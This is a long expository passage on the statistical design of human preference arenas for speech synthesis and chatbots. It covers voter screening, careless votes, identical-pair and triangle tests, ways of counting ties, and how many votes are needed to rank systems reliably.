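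Lechler and colleagues automatically deleted scores outside the ITU's interquartile limits, without asking the listener for a reason. This would be risky for synthetic speech. Suppose eight listeners give a voice between 70 and 80, and two who strongly dislike it give it 20 and 22. The rule deletes the two low scores, and the average rises from about 65 to about 76. Those two scores might well be mistakes in a codec test, but with voices they may be sincere.

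### How easily a guesser passes

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a listener check that an arena could copy. Fifteen listeners heard speech clips and chose which of two written descriptions fitted better. Eight extra trials had a known correct answer, and listeners had to get at least six right to pass. Two listeners failed, with three and five correct answers.

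Someone who guesses on all eight two-choice questions has a 14.5% chance of passing with at least six correct answers. Of the 256 equally likely sets of answers, 28 have exactly six correct, 8 have seven and 1 has eight, for a total of 37.

A stricter pass mark excludes more guessers, but it also excludes more voters who are careful. Suppose a careful voter occasionally misclicks and gets each check right 90% of the time. About 4% of such voters fail the "6 of 8" rule. If the owner requires seven correct answers, only 3.5% of guessers pass, but 19% of careful voters fail. Requiring 12 correct answers out of 16 is better than the "6 of 8" rule for both groups, with 3.8% of guessers passing and 1.7% of careful voters failing.

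Few arena visitors would put up with 16 checks, since many vote only a handful of times. Fewer checks are needed when each has more answer options, because a guesser is less likely to pass. A guesser has a 20% chance of passing a P.808 trap that asks for one particular answer out of five, and a 4% chance of passing two. On an arena with four voting buttons, a voice could ask the listener to press "both are bad", which a guesser would do 25% of the time.

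For the invented speech arena, the owner could also pair a good clip with one that stops halfway through the sentence. An old synthesizer would be less reliable as the bad clip, because a few people who are used to screen readers may honestly prefer it. A chatbot arena could show an answer to the visitor's question beside an answer to someone else's question. Any reader would notice the mismatch, whatever the question was, but the visitor would have to wait for a second real answer.

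### What arenas filter

TTS Arena already accepts some votes without counting them, much as Naderi and Cutler pay for some responses without using them. It requires accounts to be at least 30 days old and gives each vote a risk score based on its timing, voting patterns, the device and the network. It stores high-risk votes but leaves them out of the public ratings without telling the voter. Later sweeps check for groups of accounts that share an address and favour one model, and for single accounts with a strong bias. The operator then removes the suspicious votes, including old ones, and recalculates the leaderboard.

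These rules are useful against bots and organised voting, but they do little to check how well someone listens. A person with a five-year-old account who listens through a laptop speaker in a noisy room would pass them all. The only check on listening is the requirement to play enough of each clip. The bias rule could also remove honest votes from a listener who consistently prefers one system, and the site's public description doesn't give the threshold for bias.

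*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes similar filters at Chatbot Arena. The site used two commercial services to detect bots and compared each visitor's votes with the usual pattern. Zhao and colleagues still managed to submit votes automatically, casting only ties to avoid spoiling the data.

### What careless votes do to a ranking

Zhao and colleagues also simulated bad votes. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 chatbots, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. With 10% random votes, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 36th to 41st, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. When they instead made 10% of the votes favour one chosen model, that model always rose. Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral-7B-Instruct from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13b-chat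 by about ten places.

The random votes did not move the models' ranks in a consistent direction. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%. This looks like chance, which could easily have a large effect because the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. Five places may also be a small difference in score in the crowded middle of a leaderboard, but Zhao and colleagues give only ranks.

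Random votes reduce the leading model's share much less than votes that always go to its rival. In the invented arena, A should win 64% of decisive votes against B, a lead of 100 points. Suppose 20% of all votes are coin tosses. The careful 80% give A 0.8 × 64% = 51.2% of the total, and the coin tosses add another 10%. A's share is then 61.2%, and its lead shrinks to about 79 points. If the same 20% always vote for B, A gets only the 51.2%. The table shows both cases, along with a closer pair in which A should win 52%.

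| Votes | A should lead by 100 points | A should lead by 14 points |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | A wins 64%, leads by 100 | A wins 52%, leads by 14 |
| 20% random | A wins 61.2%, leads by 79 | A wins 51.6%, leads by 11 |
| 20% always for B | A wins 51.2%, leads by 8 | A wins 41.6%, trails by 59 |

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% but can't push it past 50%, so the better system still wins each pair if there are enough votes. When random votes cut A's margin over 50% from 14 percentage points to 11.2, the arena needs about 56% more votes to detect it equally well. Votes that always favour one side can push a win rate past 50%, and collecting more of them then makes the wrong order look more certain.

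This argument assumes that random votes fall evenly on all systems. If the 20% are all in comparisons involving A, perhaps because A is new and has drawn curious visitors, only A's scores shrink. If A should lead its rivals by 200 points, it would then lead by about 154 and could rank below a system with a true lead of 180.

Careless voters can consistently favour certain systems rather than vote at random, even though they don't intend to cheat. Some choose the louder clip. People who stop listening after three seconds favour systems that start well, and people with poor loudspeakers overlook a faint buzz. Matching the volume and playing whole clips prevent some of this bias, which is better than trying to identify these voters later.

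The owner can estimate how many votes are random without identifying anyone. Suppose voters get 90% of the obvious checks right. If careful people always get them right and guessers get half, then 20% of the voters are guessing. A wins half of their votes by luck, which is 10% of all votes. The owner can subtract that from A's 61.2% and divide the rest by 0.8, which gives 64% again. This works even if each visitor votes only once. However, some people who notice an obviously broken clip may still guess when the difference is small, so the true share of guesses could be higher.

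### Whom to leave out

Every screening rule changes who takes part. The ITU asks experimenters to weigh the efficiency of a screened panel against the risk of less relevant results. Cisco's filters on Prolific, for instance, exclude people with hearing difficulties, who may depend on clear synthetic speech more than anyone. A headphone check would remove people who use voice assistants through a kitchen loudspeaker, as most owners of such devices do.

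Checks may also affect some groups far more than others. Sach and colleagues translated the P.808 checks and ran them in four languages. In the first stage, 82.3% of the English work passed, compared with 62.8% of the German, 41.1% of the Chinese and 28.9% of the Japanese. At the Japanese rate, an experimenter would have to collect about 28 ratings of a clip to keep eight. The low rates may be appropriate, since people who don't understand the instructions should fail, and the researchers note that it is hard to ensure online workers are native speakers. But the translated tests might also be harder than the English ones, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the acceptance rates alone.

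The best way to limit the damage from screening is to set only the requirements needed for what the arena is trying to measure. If the owner of the invented arena wants to detect buzzes and mispronunciations, the listeners need good hearing, headphones and fluent English. If the owner wants to know which voice people like, it's enough to exclude those who didn't listen. The arena could ask whether voters wore headphones without requiring them, and check whether the ranking changes when it's calculated only from the votes of those who did.

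Even good screening can't help listeners notice errors they have no way to check. In the test by Sach and colleagues, programs cleaned up damaged recordings, and listeners who had passed all the checks rated the results. One generative program got the highest English rating, 3.69 out of 5, although by automatic measurements it changed more of the speech sounds than most of its rivals. Listeners had no transcript or clean recording to compare it with. A speech arena should therefore display the intended sentence while the clip plays.

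Excluding people who disagree with everyone else is a way to screen participants without special clips. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes one such method from video testing in its *subject screening* guide, and warns that it may exclude a person who scores everything higher or lower than others but ranks the videos in the same order.

The rule can do worse damage when applied to preferences. If voters split 60 to 40 between systems A and F, as in the earlier example of two camps, an operator who removes everyone who usually votes against the majority will delete the 40% and report that A wins every time. The operator may then take the agreement among the remaining votes as proof that the screening worked.

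Even careful people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to score answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a study by Chandra and colleagues, the 13 listeners who passed the checks chose the same description as another listener 67% of the time, against 50% by chance, and split fairly evenly on 45 of the 100 pairs. The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs, but a filter based on agreement would still have rejected many honest judgments as careless.

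Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since rankings tend to agree more than single votes do. This would be fairer than comparing individual votes, but few visitors vote often enough to produce a reliable ranking, and it would still penalise unusual taste. They also suggest asking voters to give a reason, which is safer. Writing a short explanation encourages people to think, and an explanation unrelated to either answer is good evidence that the voter didn't read the answers.

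The owner of the invented arena should therefore exclude people only for failing checks with a known answer or for clear signs of fraud. A voter who recognises the clip that stops halfway but always prefers F to A should stay in. The owner should also publish the checks. In *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation*, Morrison, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out that papers routinely leave out how researchers screened participants, and that others need the screening code to repeat the test.

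## Checking that voters can tell the samples apart

A voter with good headphones can pass every check, play both clips to the end and still hear no difference between them. On TTS Arena they have to pick one anyway, and their guess looks the same as a real preference in the data. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* covers tests in which people say which of two products they prefer, much as arena voters do. In an earlier edition, ASTM noted that the method does not address whether people perceive the two samples as different.

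In the invented speech arena, D beats E and A beats C, each with 65% of the votes. D wins because of a faint buzz that 30% of voters hear, while A wins because of taste. The arena's owner could tell such cases apart by finding out how people vote when there is no difference to hear, or by testing directly whether they can hear one.

### Preferences between identical products

In a 1980 study, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers two essentially identical cigarettes, A from the beginning of a production run and B from the end of the same run. People compared them on flavour, aftertaste and other attributes, then gave an overall preference. About 40% preferred A, 40% preferred B and 20% had no preference. The split was nearly the same for each of the four brands tested, with 1,787 people in all.

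The sensory scientist Michael O'Mahony later worked on several similar experiments. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave pairs of supposedly identical products to more than 2,000 consumers. With potato chips, about 70% reported a preference, and about 30% chose "no preference" wherever that option appeared on the answer sheet. When the sheet offered two or three versions of "no preference", up to 60% chose one of them.

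Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that most consumers stated a preference between identical chips, orange juices or cookies. The researchers attribute this to hints in the test itself. Someone who is given two cups and asked "Which do you prefer?" may reasonably assume that the cups differ. Asking people to rate how much they liked each product reduced false preferences only slightly.

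The rate also varies between countries. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese. The Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%.

No two potato chips are identical, so a few of these preferences may have been real. An arena can remove that doubt by playing the same file twice. But its visitors sit alone at a screen and judge sounds or text, so the operator shouldn't assume that the rates for food apply to them.

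### The triangle test

A triangle test has a correct answer, unlike a preference question. The listener gets three samples, two of them identical, and has to find the odd one out, guessing if necessary. ISO 4120 sets out the procedure. The order is chosen at random from the six possible ones (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB), so someone who hears no difference is right one time in three on average.

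When people are asked whether two clips are the same or different, they vary in how sure they want to be before they answer "different". *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* (1992) warns that such biases can influence how well people seem to tell samples apart. In a triangle test, being quick to report differences doesn't improve a listener's score.

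The experimenter calculates how likely listeners would be to pick the odd clip at least as often if they were all guessing. Suppose 20 listeners compare D and E in the invented test. If they all guessed, six or seven would pick the odd clip on average. The chance of ten or more doing so is 9.2%, and the chance of 11 or more is 3.8%. At the usual 5% level, the owner therefore needs at least 11 correct answers to conclude that some listeners can hear the buzz.

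If 30% of listeners hear the buzz and the rest guess, about 53% (0.3 + 0.7/3) should find the odd clip. Nearly all listeners should find it when comparing A and C, whose voices everyone can tell apart. The triangle test can therefore distinguish between these two pairs, which looked identical in the votes. However, 53% of 20 listeners is just under the 11 correct answers needed to pass, so the owner would miss the buzz about half the time. A failed triangle test therefore doesn't prove that two systems sound the same.

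### Differences that people hear but don't care about

*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) reports triangle and preference tests on the same systems. Speech enhancement programs remove noise from recordings, and the best ones now get such similar scores that it's unclear whether listeners would notice the remaining differences. The study compared four of these programs (MP-SENet, MambAttention, MeanFlowSE and StoRM) with each other and with clean speech, which makes ten pairs.

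The researchers took 45 noisy recordings, cut them to four seconds, ran them through the programs and matched the loudness. They tested three of the ten pairs on each recording. Ninety-two volunteers who had no known hearing impairment and had passed a headphone check took part online. Each completed 30 triangle trials and 30 preference trials, in separate blocks. In the preference trials, listeners heard two versions and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference".

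The listeners found the odd clip in 1,775 of 2,541 triangle trials (69.9%), compared with an expected 847 (33.3%) from guessing. Average success was above chance for every pair, ranging from 56% for MambAttention against MeanFlowSE to 83% for StoRM against clean speech. These averages are hard to compare because different pairs used different recordings, and success varied widely between recordings. Averaged over its three pairs, one recording had a success rate of 34%, close to chance, while another had 100%.

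Each recording had only about 56 triangle answers. If the true rate were 70% for every recording, chance would typically move a recording's result by up to 12 percentage points either way, far less than the observed range. Differences must therefore be easier to hear on some recordings than on others. A speech arena could likewise use a small triangle test to find lines on which listeners can tell the systems apart.

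In the preference trials, listeners chose one of the two versions 68% of the time. The share was highest for MeanFlowSE against clean speech, at 84%, and lowest for MeanFlowSE against StoRM, at 51%. Listeners tended to prefer both MambAttention and clean speech to the other three programs. They showed no clear preference among those three, and on average they liked MambAttention as much as clean speech. Even so, they could tell the two versions in each of these pairs apart better than chance.

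MambAttention and MeanFlowSE were the hardest pair to tell apart, yet listeners still tended to prefer MambAttention. So how hard a difference is to hear doesn't reliably predict whether people will care about it. Conversely, a listener may easily hear that one program leaves a faint hiss and another dulls the voice, but be equally happy with either.

Jepsen and Jensen also checked whether automatic measures could replace the listeners. PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with success in the triangle test. The best of the 20 measures, which estimates intelligibility, reached 0.62. That measure might help an operator choose pairs to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the test. The listener results are also uncertain, because the volunteers used different equipment in different rooms and gave only about 19 triangle answers for each pair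 on each recording.

### Correcting for guesses

The 69.9% success rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose listeners hear the difference in a share *d* of the trials and guess in the rest. Then

share correct = d + (1 − d)/3

d = (share correct − 1/3) / (2/3)

For this study, (0.699 − 0.333)/0.667 ≈ 0.55, so on this assumption listeners heard the difference in about 55% of the trials. This is an average over trials, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the listeners could hear the differences and the others couldn't.

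The correction also assumes that a listener either hears the difference with certainty or has no idea. In practice, people often have a vague impression that one clip is the odd one out, and sometimes they're wrong. Bi and Kuesten, in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, describe a graded measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between two samples relative to the random variation in how a person perceives them. In theory, d′ doesn't depend on the test used to estimate it. Under the usual model for triangle tests, 69.9% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5.

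The two approaches lead to quite different predictions. Suppose the same listeners heard two clips that differed only in noise and had to say which was noisier. They should be right about 96% of the time if their d′ is 2.5, but only about 77% of the time if they either hear the difference or guess. A triangle test is harder because listeners must compare three clips without knowing what kind of difference to listen for, so the 55% estimate may greatly understate what they could notice in an easier task.

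For the same reason, it's risky to compare the triangle result with the 68% of preference trials in which listeners chose a version. Jepsen and Jensen note that 68% is slightly below the triangle test's success rate, but that success rate includes correct guesses. If listeners really heard the difference in only 55% of trials, some of them probably stated preferences without hearing one. Most consumers in the food experiments didn't choose "no preference" when they couldn't tell two samples apart, although Jepsen and Jensen expected people to do so. Their study didn't include pairs of identical clips, which could have shown how often listeners stated false preferences.

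### Identical pairs in an arena

The owner of the invented arena could add a "no preference" button and play the same file twice in one vote out of 20, leaving those votes out of the ranking. After 10,000 votes, 500 would be on identical pairs. The rules should mention that some pairs are identical, but the site shouldn't reveal which ones until the end of the visit. A voter who learns earlier that they preferred a clip to itself may become wary and choose "no preference" more often afterward.

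Suppose 500 voters hear an identical pair and another 500 hear systems C and D, with these results:

| | First option | No preference | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair (left, right) | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) |
| Real pair (C, D) | 220 (44%) | 100 (20%) | 180 (36%) |

In both rows, 80% of the votes are decisive, so the number of people who chose C or D is not evidence that anyone heard a difference between them. Without testing an identical pair, an operator might have taken the 80% as a sign of strong opinions.

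The split between C and D can still provide evidence that voters hear a difference. If the arena randomises which system plays first, and voters hear no difference, C and D should each get about half of the 400 decisive votes. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10 votes. C's 220 votes are 20 above the expected 200, so z = 2.0. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time, so the result is modest evidence that some voters hear a difference and prefer C.

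Identical pairs are more informative when tastes are divided. Suppose 46% of voters prefer B, 46% prefer F and 8% call a tie. Neither voice leads, but 92% of the votes are decisive, compared with 80% for the identical pair. With 500 voters in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, so voters probably hear the difference clearly and disagree about which voice is better. A 50:50 split on TTS Arena could mean that voters disagree in this way or that they are all guessing.

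The identical-pair result is an estimate. With 500 votes, a 20% share of "no preference" is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) show that testing a real pair against the identical-pair rate as if that rate were known exactly gives too many false alarms, unless the rate comes from a very large sample. They recommend tests that account for the uncertainty in both sets of votes. Because of the differences between countries, the two sets should also come from similar voters.

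Researchers could also use identical pairs as another screening test and discard everyone who states a false preference. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe this use but warn that it greatly reduces the sample. In the invented example, only 100 of the 500 people would remain. Many of the other 400 may hear well enough to judge a pair with a real difference, but feel that they ought to choose even when the samples sound the same.

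A triangle test is a better way to find out who can hear a particular difference. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) examines a format in which each person does two triangle tests and then one preference test. Someone who guesses has a one in nine chance of passing both triangle tests, so the experimenter can look separately at the preferences of those who passed. Few arena visitors would do two extra tests to cast one vote, but a small paid panel could.

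Asking both questions in a single trial can cause a new bias. *Duo‐Trio Difference‐Preference Test with Two Replications* (Kim and Lee, 2015) reports a test in which 208 consumers matched a sample of fermented milk to a reference and also stated a preference. They tended to prefer the sample they thought matched the reference. The owner should therefore keep the questions in separate blocks, as Jepsen and Jensen did.

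### Two outputs from the same model

An arena can play voters the same file twice or play them two readings of a line by the same system. Because a generative model's readings vary, the two comparisons measure different things.

Any preference between identical files is false, but a preference between two different readings by system D may be genuine, because one reading may stress the right word and the other the wrong one. Since D is both the "first system" and the "second system", each should still win half of the decisive votes over many randomised pairs, but the share of votes that are decisive may be higher than for identical files.

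Suppose 80% of votes are decisive for identical files, 88% for two readings by D, and 89% for D against E. Most of the nine-point increase from the first figure to the last comes from differences between one reading and the next. Without the middle figure, the owner might attribute all of it to the difference between the systems. No arena seems to have published results for pairs of readings by the same system, although any operator with access to the models could collect them.

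The triangle test needs a similar adjustment. If a listener hears one reading by D twice and one reading by E, they may pick out the odd clip because of a random pause that D could also make in its next reading. A fairer test uses two different readings by D and one by E, and the listener picks the one from a different system. The chance of guessing correctly is still one in three, but the listener now has to recognise something typical of a system. This test is useful for comparing two versions of one model that speak with the same voice, since almost all listeners can already tell different voices apart.

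Identical pairs are of little use for text because readers can see at once that every word is the same. Different answers are also easy to tell apart, so the operator would learn little from a triangle test. The operator would learn more by showing a voter the same pair again and checking whether they make the same choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how language models should use what they remember about a user, reports a repeat test. Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. If some choices were stable and the rest random, 36% would be stable, and half of the remaining 64% would match by chance. The 36% is a rough estimate because the sample was small and people could also answer "about the same". People may also have changed their minds even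 though they could tell the answers apart both times. Choices were less consistent when the person had originally called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test models.

### What the buttons mean

Standards and researchers disagree about whether people should have to choose. ASTM allows either a forced choice or a "no preference" option. ISO's standard for paired comparisons requires a choice, according to Jepsen and Jensen, who departed from it to distinguish indifference from disagreement. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development*, a review, recommends including a "no preference" option because it provides more information.

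The answers are hard to interpret, though. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) had 100 consumers compare fruit drinks that differed slightly in sugar, and chips with full or reduced salt. In every type of test, fewer than 30% chose "no preference", and this group included both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't.

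A "tie" button is even more ambiguous. A voter may press it because the two answers are equally good, because they're equally bad and there is no separate button for that, or because reading them closely is too much work. "Both are bad" has a clearer meaning. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a judgment that neither answer met the voter's own standard. But one answer can still be much worse than the other, and the vote doesn't record which.

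In the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", a share that rose over time. More than a third of the votes therefore had no winner. That fraction can't be compared directly with the fraction in arenas that have fewer buttons, because Jeon and colleagues found that people choose "no preference" more often when they have more ways to do so.

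The invented speech arena needs only one "no preference" button, with an optional question after the vote, "Could you hear a difference?" The question can't influence that vote because it comes later. Voters who answer yes may be mistaken, so the owner should still check a few important pairs with triangle tests. A chatbot arena has more reason to keep "both are bad", because users need to know how often both answers are inadequate.

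### Counting ties

The analyst has to decide what a tie vote implies about the systems. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses two common methods. One counts a tie as half a win for each system and fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The other is Davidson's 1970 model, which predicts ties as a third outcome.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, argue for forced choice over splitting "no preference" votes in half. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference seemed too small. Splitting those votes narrowed the confidence intervals, but the estimated differences were consistently too small, and this error outweighed the gain in precision. Someone who slightly prefers C may choose "no preference", and half of that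 vote then goes to D.

This is a stronger argument against splitting ties evenly than against offering a tie button. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that a model of ties could remove the error, but that it requires votes on identical pairs, which their software can't use. Jepsen and Jensen cite hearing-aid and sound-quality research in which a tie option tended to make results more precise.

In Davidson's model, each system has a strength π, and a constant ν ("nu") describes how readily voters choose a tie. The probabilities of the three outcomes are in the proportions

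C wins : D wins : tie = πC : πD : ν√(πC × πD)

In the invented example, ν is 20/40 = 0.5 for the identical pair and 20/√(44 × 36), also about 0.5, for C and D. The model can therefore fit both rows of the table with the same tendency to choose ties and a small advantage for C. It also predicts fewer ties as the gap between systems grows, down to about 13% at 400 points.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) compares this with an older model by Rao and Kupper. They assume that a voter chooses a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Bojesen Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2012), in *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, describe a similar model from sensory science, with one number for the difference between the products and another for the threshold. The choice of method changes the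 gap between C and D:

| Treatment of the 100 "no preference" votes | C's lead over D |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35 points |
| Davidson's model | 35 points |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 29 points |
| Half a win for each system | 28 points |

The methods differ in what they assume people who chose "no preference" would do if forced to choose. Leaving these votes out assumes that these people would favour C by 55 to 45, like everyone else. Splitting the votes evenly assumes that they would choose at random. Rao and Kupper's model comes close to the second assumption for this pair, because in that model only people who perceive a small difference choose a tie.

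*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether ties are useful evidence about the models. Ties made up 30% to 40% of the votes in three sets of arena data. In an Elo system, a tie lowers the higher-rated model's rating because that model was predicted to do better. When the researchers stopped changing the ratings after ties, the ratings predicted outcomes 1% to 3% more accurately. This small gain suggests that many ties are a poor sign of equal strength. For instance, two models of unequal strength may tie because the question is easy enough for both to answer correctly.

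The owner of the speech arena could test these assumptions by hiding the "no preference" button from a random half of the visitors. If C wins 55% of the forced choices, the usual practice of leaving ties out is about right for this pair. If it wins 54%, splitting ties evenly is closer. Distinguishing 55% from 54% would take tens of thousands of votes on one pair, but the owner could pool results from all 15 pairs, and those with larger gaps would show the difference more clearly.

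## Collecting enough votes and fitting the ranking

The owner of the invented speech arena usually wants to know whether one system is better than another at all. If voters choose C over D 55% of the time, C should lead by about 35 points. With too few votes, chance can hide that lead or reverse it.

### How many votes a gap needs

Suppose C and D get 784 decisive votes. If voters had no overall preference, C's share would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√784, or 1.8 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the owner would call C better if its share were at least 53.5%, which is 1.96 standard deviations above 50%. If C's true share is 55%, that threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below it, and C reaches the threshold about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real difference the power of the test.

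For other win rates, the number of independent decisive votes needed for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) = 1.96/δ²

where δ is the distance from 50%, such as 0.05 for a win rate of 55%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same formula with 90% power, which takes about a third more votes.

| True win rate | Gap in points | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
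|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 35 | 784 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the distance from 50% quadruples the number of votes needed. Directly confirming the seven-point lead at the top of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 would take about 19,600 decisive votes between the top two models. These figures exclude votes without a winner. If 20% of voters have no preference, the owner must collect 980 votes to get 784 decisive ones.

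If the Bradley–Terry model holds, votes on other pairs can replace some of the direct votes needed to compare two systems. If the six invented systems are close in strength and all 15 pairs get the same number of votes, including results against shared opponents makes each estimated gap as precise as three times as many direct votes would. The owner then needs about 261 votes per pair, or 3,920 in all. With the planned 1,500 votes (100 lines in each of 15 pairings), the owner could reliably detect only gaps of about 57 points or more.

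Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each. In half of them, the stronger model won at least 82% of the time, a difference detectable with about 26 votes. In six pairs, the stronger model won less than 60% of the time, and a typical pair in this group needed about 500 votes. Close pairs were a minority, although Lee's abstract says that most comparisons have small margins. But close pairs decide the order at the top of a leaderboard, and Lee is right that an inconclusive result there often means there were too few votes rather than that the models are equal.

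Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, and compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions. Results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the arena as on MT-Bench. However, hardly any arena prompt is used twice, so chance variation in a single vote is counted as a difference between prompts. The typical margin was also no larger on MT-Bench, where it was 28.5 percentage points from an even split, compared with 32.1 in the arena, though the two sets contained different numbers of pairs.

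Choosing prompts is more worthwhile when a difference shows up on only a few kinds of prompt. Lee proves that if the difference is spread evenly over all kinds, no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than giving each kind its usual share. If most of the difference is in a few kinds, a small first round of votes can find them. In the earlier invented example, A and F differed only on sentences with numbers or abbreviations. Detecting F's lead would take about 12,500 votes if 5% of the sentences had them, and about 30 if all did.

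Lee suggests planning from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. If one model wins 56% of 50 votes, the formula gives a required sample of 731 votes at 90% power. But the 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, and at 70% the required sample would be only 66. The owner would do better to decide beforehand which gap is worth finding, since a buyer choosing a voice for an audiobook may not care about a gap of 14 points.

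### Repeated votes from the same people

All these numbers assume independent votes. Suppose half of the voters choose C 71% of the time and the other half 39%, for an average of 55%. Two votes from the same person are then more alike than two votes from different people, with a correlation *ρ* of about 0.1. If each person votes *m* times on this pair, the owner has to multiply the required number by

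1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person casts 20 votes, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 2.9, so the leaderboard owner needs about 2,270 votes from 114 people instead of one vote each from 784 people. If only 20 people take part, their votes can never provide more information than 200 independent votes, however many they cast.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If the owner collects 784 votes on 100 lines, each line gets about eight. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes on the same line, the 784 votes are worth about 466 independent votes as evidence about other lines. Adding lines would then help more than adding votes on the same lines. Chatbot Arena largely avoids this problem because its visitors write new prompts. When Lee allowed for correlation within prompts, the standard errors hardly changed. New prompts don't solve the problem of a regular visitor who votes on hundreds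 of them.

Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) point out in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* that the usual confidence interval omits variation from which raters are picked and from how each rater changes over time. When repeating speech tests in *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) used clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated judgments within a group.

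Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data, leaving out some items and using others several times, and recalculates the scores. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk draw whole participants, keeping each person's judgments together. An arena that draws single votes treats one person who cast 500 votes as 500 people, so its intervals are too narrow. An arena can draw whole voters if it stores an anonymous code for each one, as Music Arena does.

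### Why 20 assessors can be enough

A MUSHRA test uses a repeated-measures design, in which each assessor scores every system on every excerpt. The experimenter then analyses the differences within each assessor's scores.

Suppose the scores that different people give one voice in the invented laboratory test have a standard deviation of 15 points, because some assessors are stricter than others. A strict assessor marks down both C and D, so the difference between each assessor's two scores has a smaller standard deviation, say 8 points. Twenty assessors can then detect a true difference of about 5.3 points with 80% power. If one group scored only C and another only D, the laboratory would need about 126 people in each group to detect the same difference with the same power.

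Differences in how strict people are also cancel out in an arena vote, since the same person judges both systems. But each vote compares only two systems on one line, while each assessor covers all six systems on nine sentences.

The ITU acknowledges that the small panel has limits. Laboratories that can't control the conditions tightly may need more people. In principle, the result holds only for the experienced listeners who took part, though a larger panel makes it more convincing for others like them. Twenty people is a small sample for measuring taste. If 60% of the public prefers A to F, a random panel of 20 would show a majority for A only about three quarters of the time.

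The ITU also allows the experimenter to analyse the scores during the test and stop once the difference is significant. Each extra look increases the risk of finding a significant result by chance. The same risk arises when someone watches a live leaderboard and announces a winner as soon as two intervals stop overlapping. The leaderboard's owner should fix the number of votes in advance or use a stricter threshold that allows for repeated looks.

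### A speech ranking from 1,915 raters

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) combines the paired votes of an arena with much of a laboratory's control. The researchers compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages, using 5,357 sentences that language experts had checked. Some sentences mixed in English words, and others contained numerals or formulas. The 1,915 paid raters were native speakers from 22 states and made more than 120,000 comparisons.

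Applicants first had to pick the better of a clean recording and a clearly degraded one. Those who passed made further choices and justified them using the study's criteria. The applicants selected from this group then received training. In each trial, a rater saw a sentence and heard two anonymous systems read it. The voices were matched by gender when a system offered more than one. After listening to both, the rater chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad".

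The program locked the overall vote before the rater compared the same clips on intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise, and hallucinations such as skipped words. The overall vote can still influence the detailed answers, since raters may want to justify their choice. A model trained on the detailed answers in some languages predicted the preferred system in other languages 86% of the time, with expressiveness and intelligibility the most useful criteria. The influence of the overall vote may explain part of this accuracy.

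| System | Score | Comparisons | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1,129 ± 3 | 46,023 | 10 |
| ElevenLabs V3 | 1,056 ± 2 | 40,800 | 9 |
| Sonic 3 | 1,051 ± 3 | 33,795 | 8 |
| Bulbul V3 Beta | 1,022 ± 3 | 42,221 | 9 |
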